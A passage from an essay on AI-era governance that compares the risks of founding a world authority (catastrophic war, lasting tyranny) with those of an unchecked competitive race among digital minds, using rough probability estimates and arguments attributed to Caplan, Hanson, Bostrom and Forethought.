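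A fairly safe authority could therefore help protect human wages and limit competition between governments, at least while chips remained hard to make. Limiting the race among digital minds themselves would require a much more dangerous authority.

### Comparing the possible mistakes

Caplan concedes that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he thinks history favours moderation and inaction more than people realise, and warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government.

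His numbers allow a rough comparison. Suppose that an attempt to build a world authority has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic war, and that if the attempt succeeds, there is a 25% chance of a lasting tyranny. The chance of one disaster or the other is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29

If a permanent race to the bottom would be as bad as the war or the tyranny, and a good authority would certainly prevent it, the attempt is worth making only if the race would otherwise be more than 29% likely. If the tyranny would instead be three times as bad as the race, that threshold rises to 76%. Assadi's lower bound for the probability of an evolutionary future is about 10%, which is below both thresholds, but the true probability could be far higher.

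This calculation leaves out the risk that tyranny arises even without a world authority. If there is a 10% chance that a permissive state outgrows everyone else and then rules them as badly as a tyrannical world authority would, the first threshold falls from 29% to about 19%.

How much worse tyranny would be than the race depends partly on whose lives are at stake. If Hanson is right that life at subsistence could be good, most digital minds might greatly prefer the race. But a tyranny could also include everything people fear about the bottom of the race. Caplan notes that slave labour was an important part of the Soviet and Nazi economies, and a ruler who owned all the hardware could give every copy only enough to cover its running cost. No competitor would force him to do this, though, and he would have less need for brutality if his subjects were docile.

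The mistakes also differ in how long people have to correct them. In the first years of a race, states could still form a coalition or an authority to oppose it, though this would become harder as the permissive states grew. People might have much less time to correct a bad authority if it staffed its police with copies from the start.

The risk of war is hard to avoid on any route to a world authority. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very damaging while other powers can resist, and that trying to prevent one could be damaging too. Forethought expects that countries outside a project that might become a world government would be more tempted to steal its AI, cut corners on safety or attack. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Such assurances would be hard to believe for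 the reason Fearon gave: the project would be far stronger by the time it had to keep them.

A coalition of sovereign states would risk war each time it punished a violation, though the risk would be smaller than that of founding a world authority. If the coalition's risk were 0.5% a year, it would add up to about 20% over 45 years. If founding the authority carried a 20% risk of war, the authority would be more dangerous than the coalition over periods shorter than 45 years and safer over longer ones, provided it kept the peace and avoided civil war.
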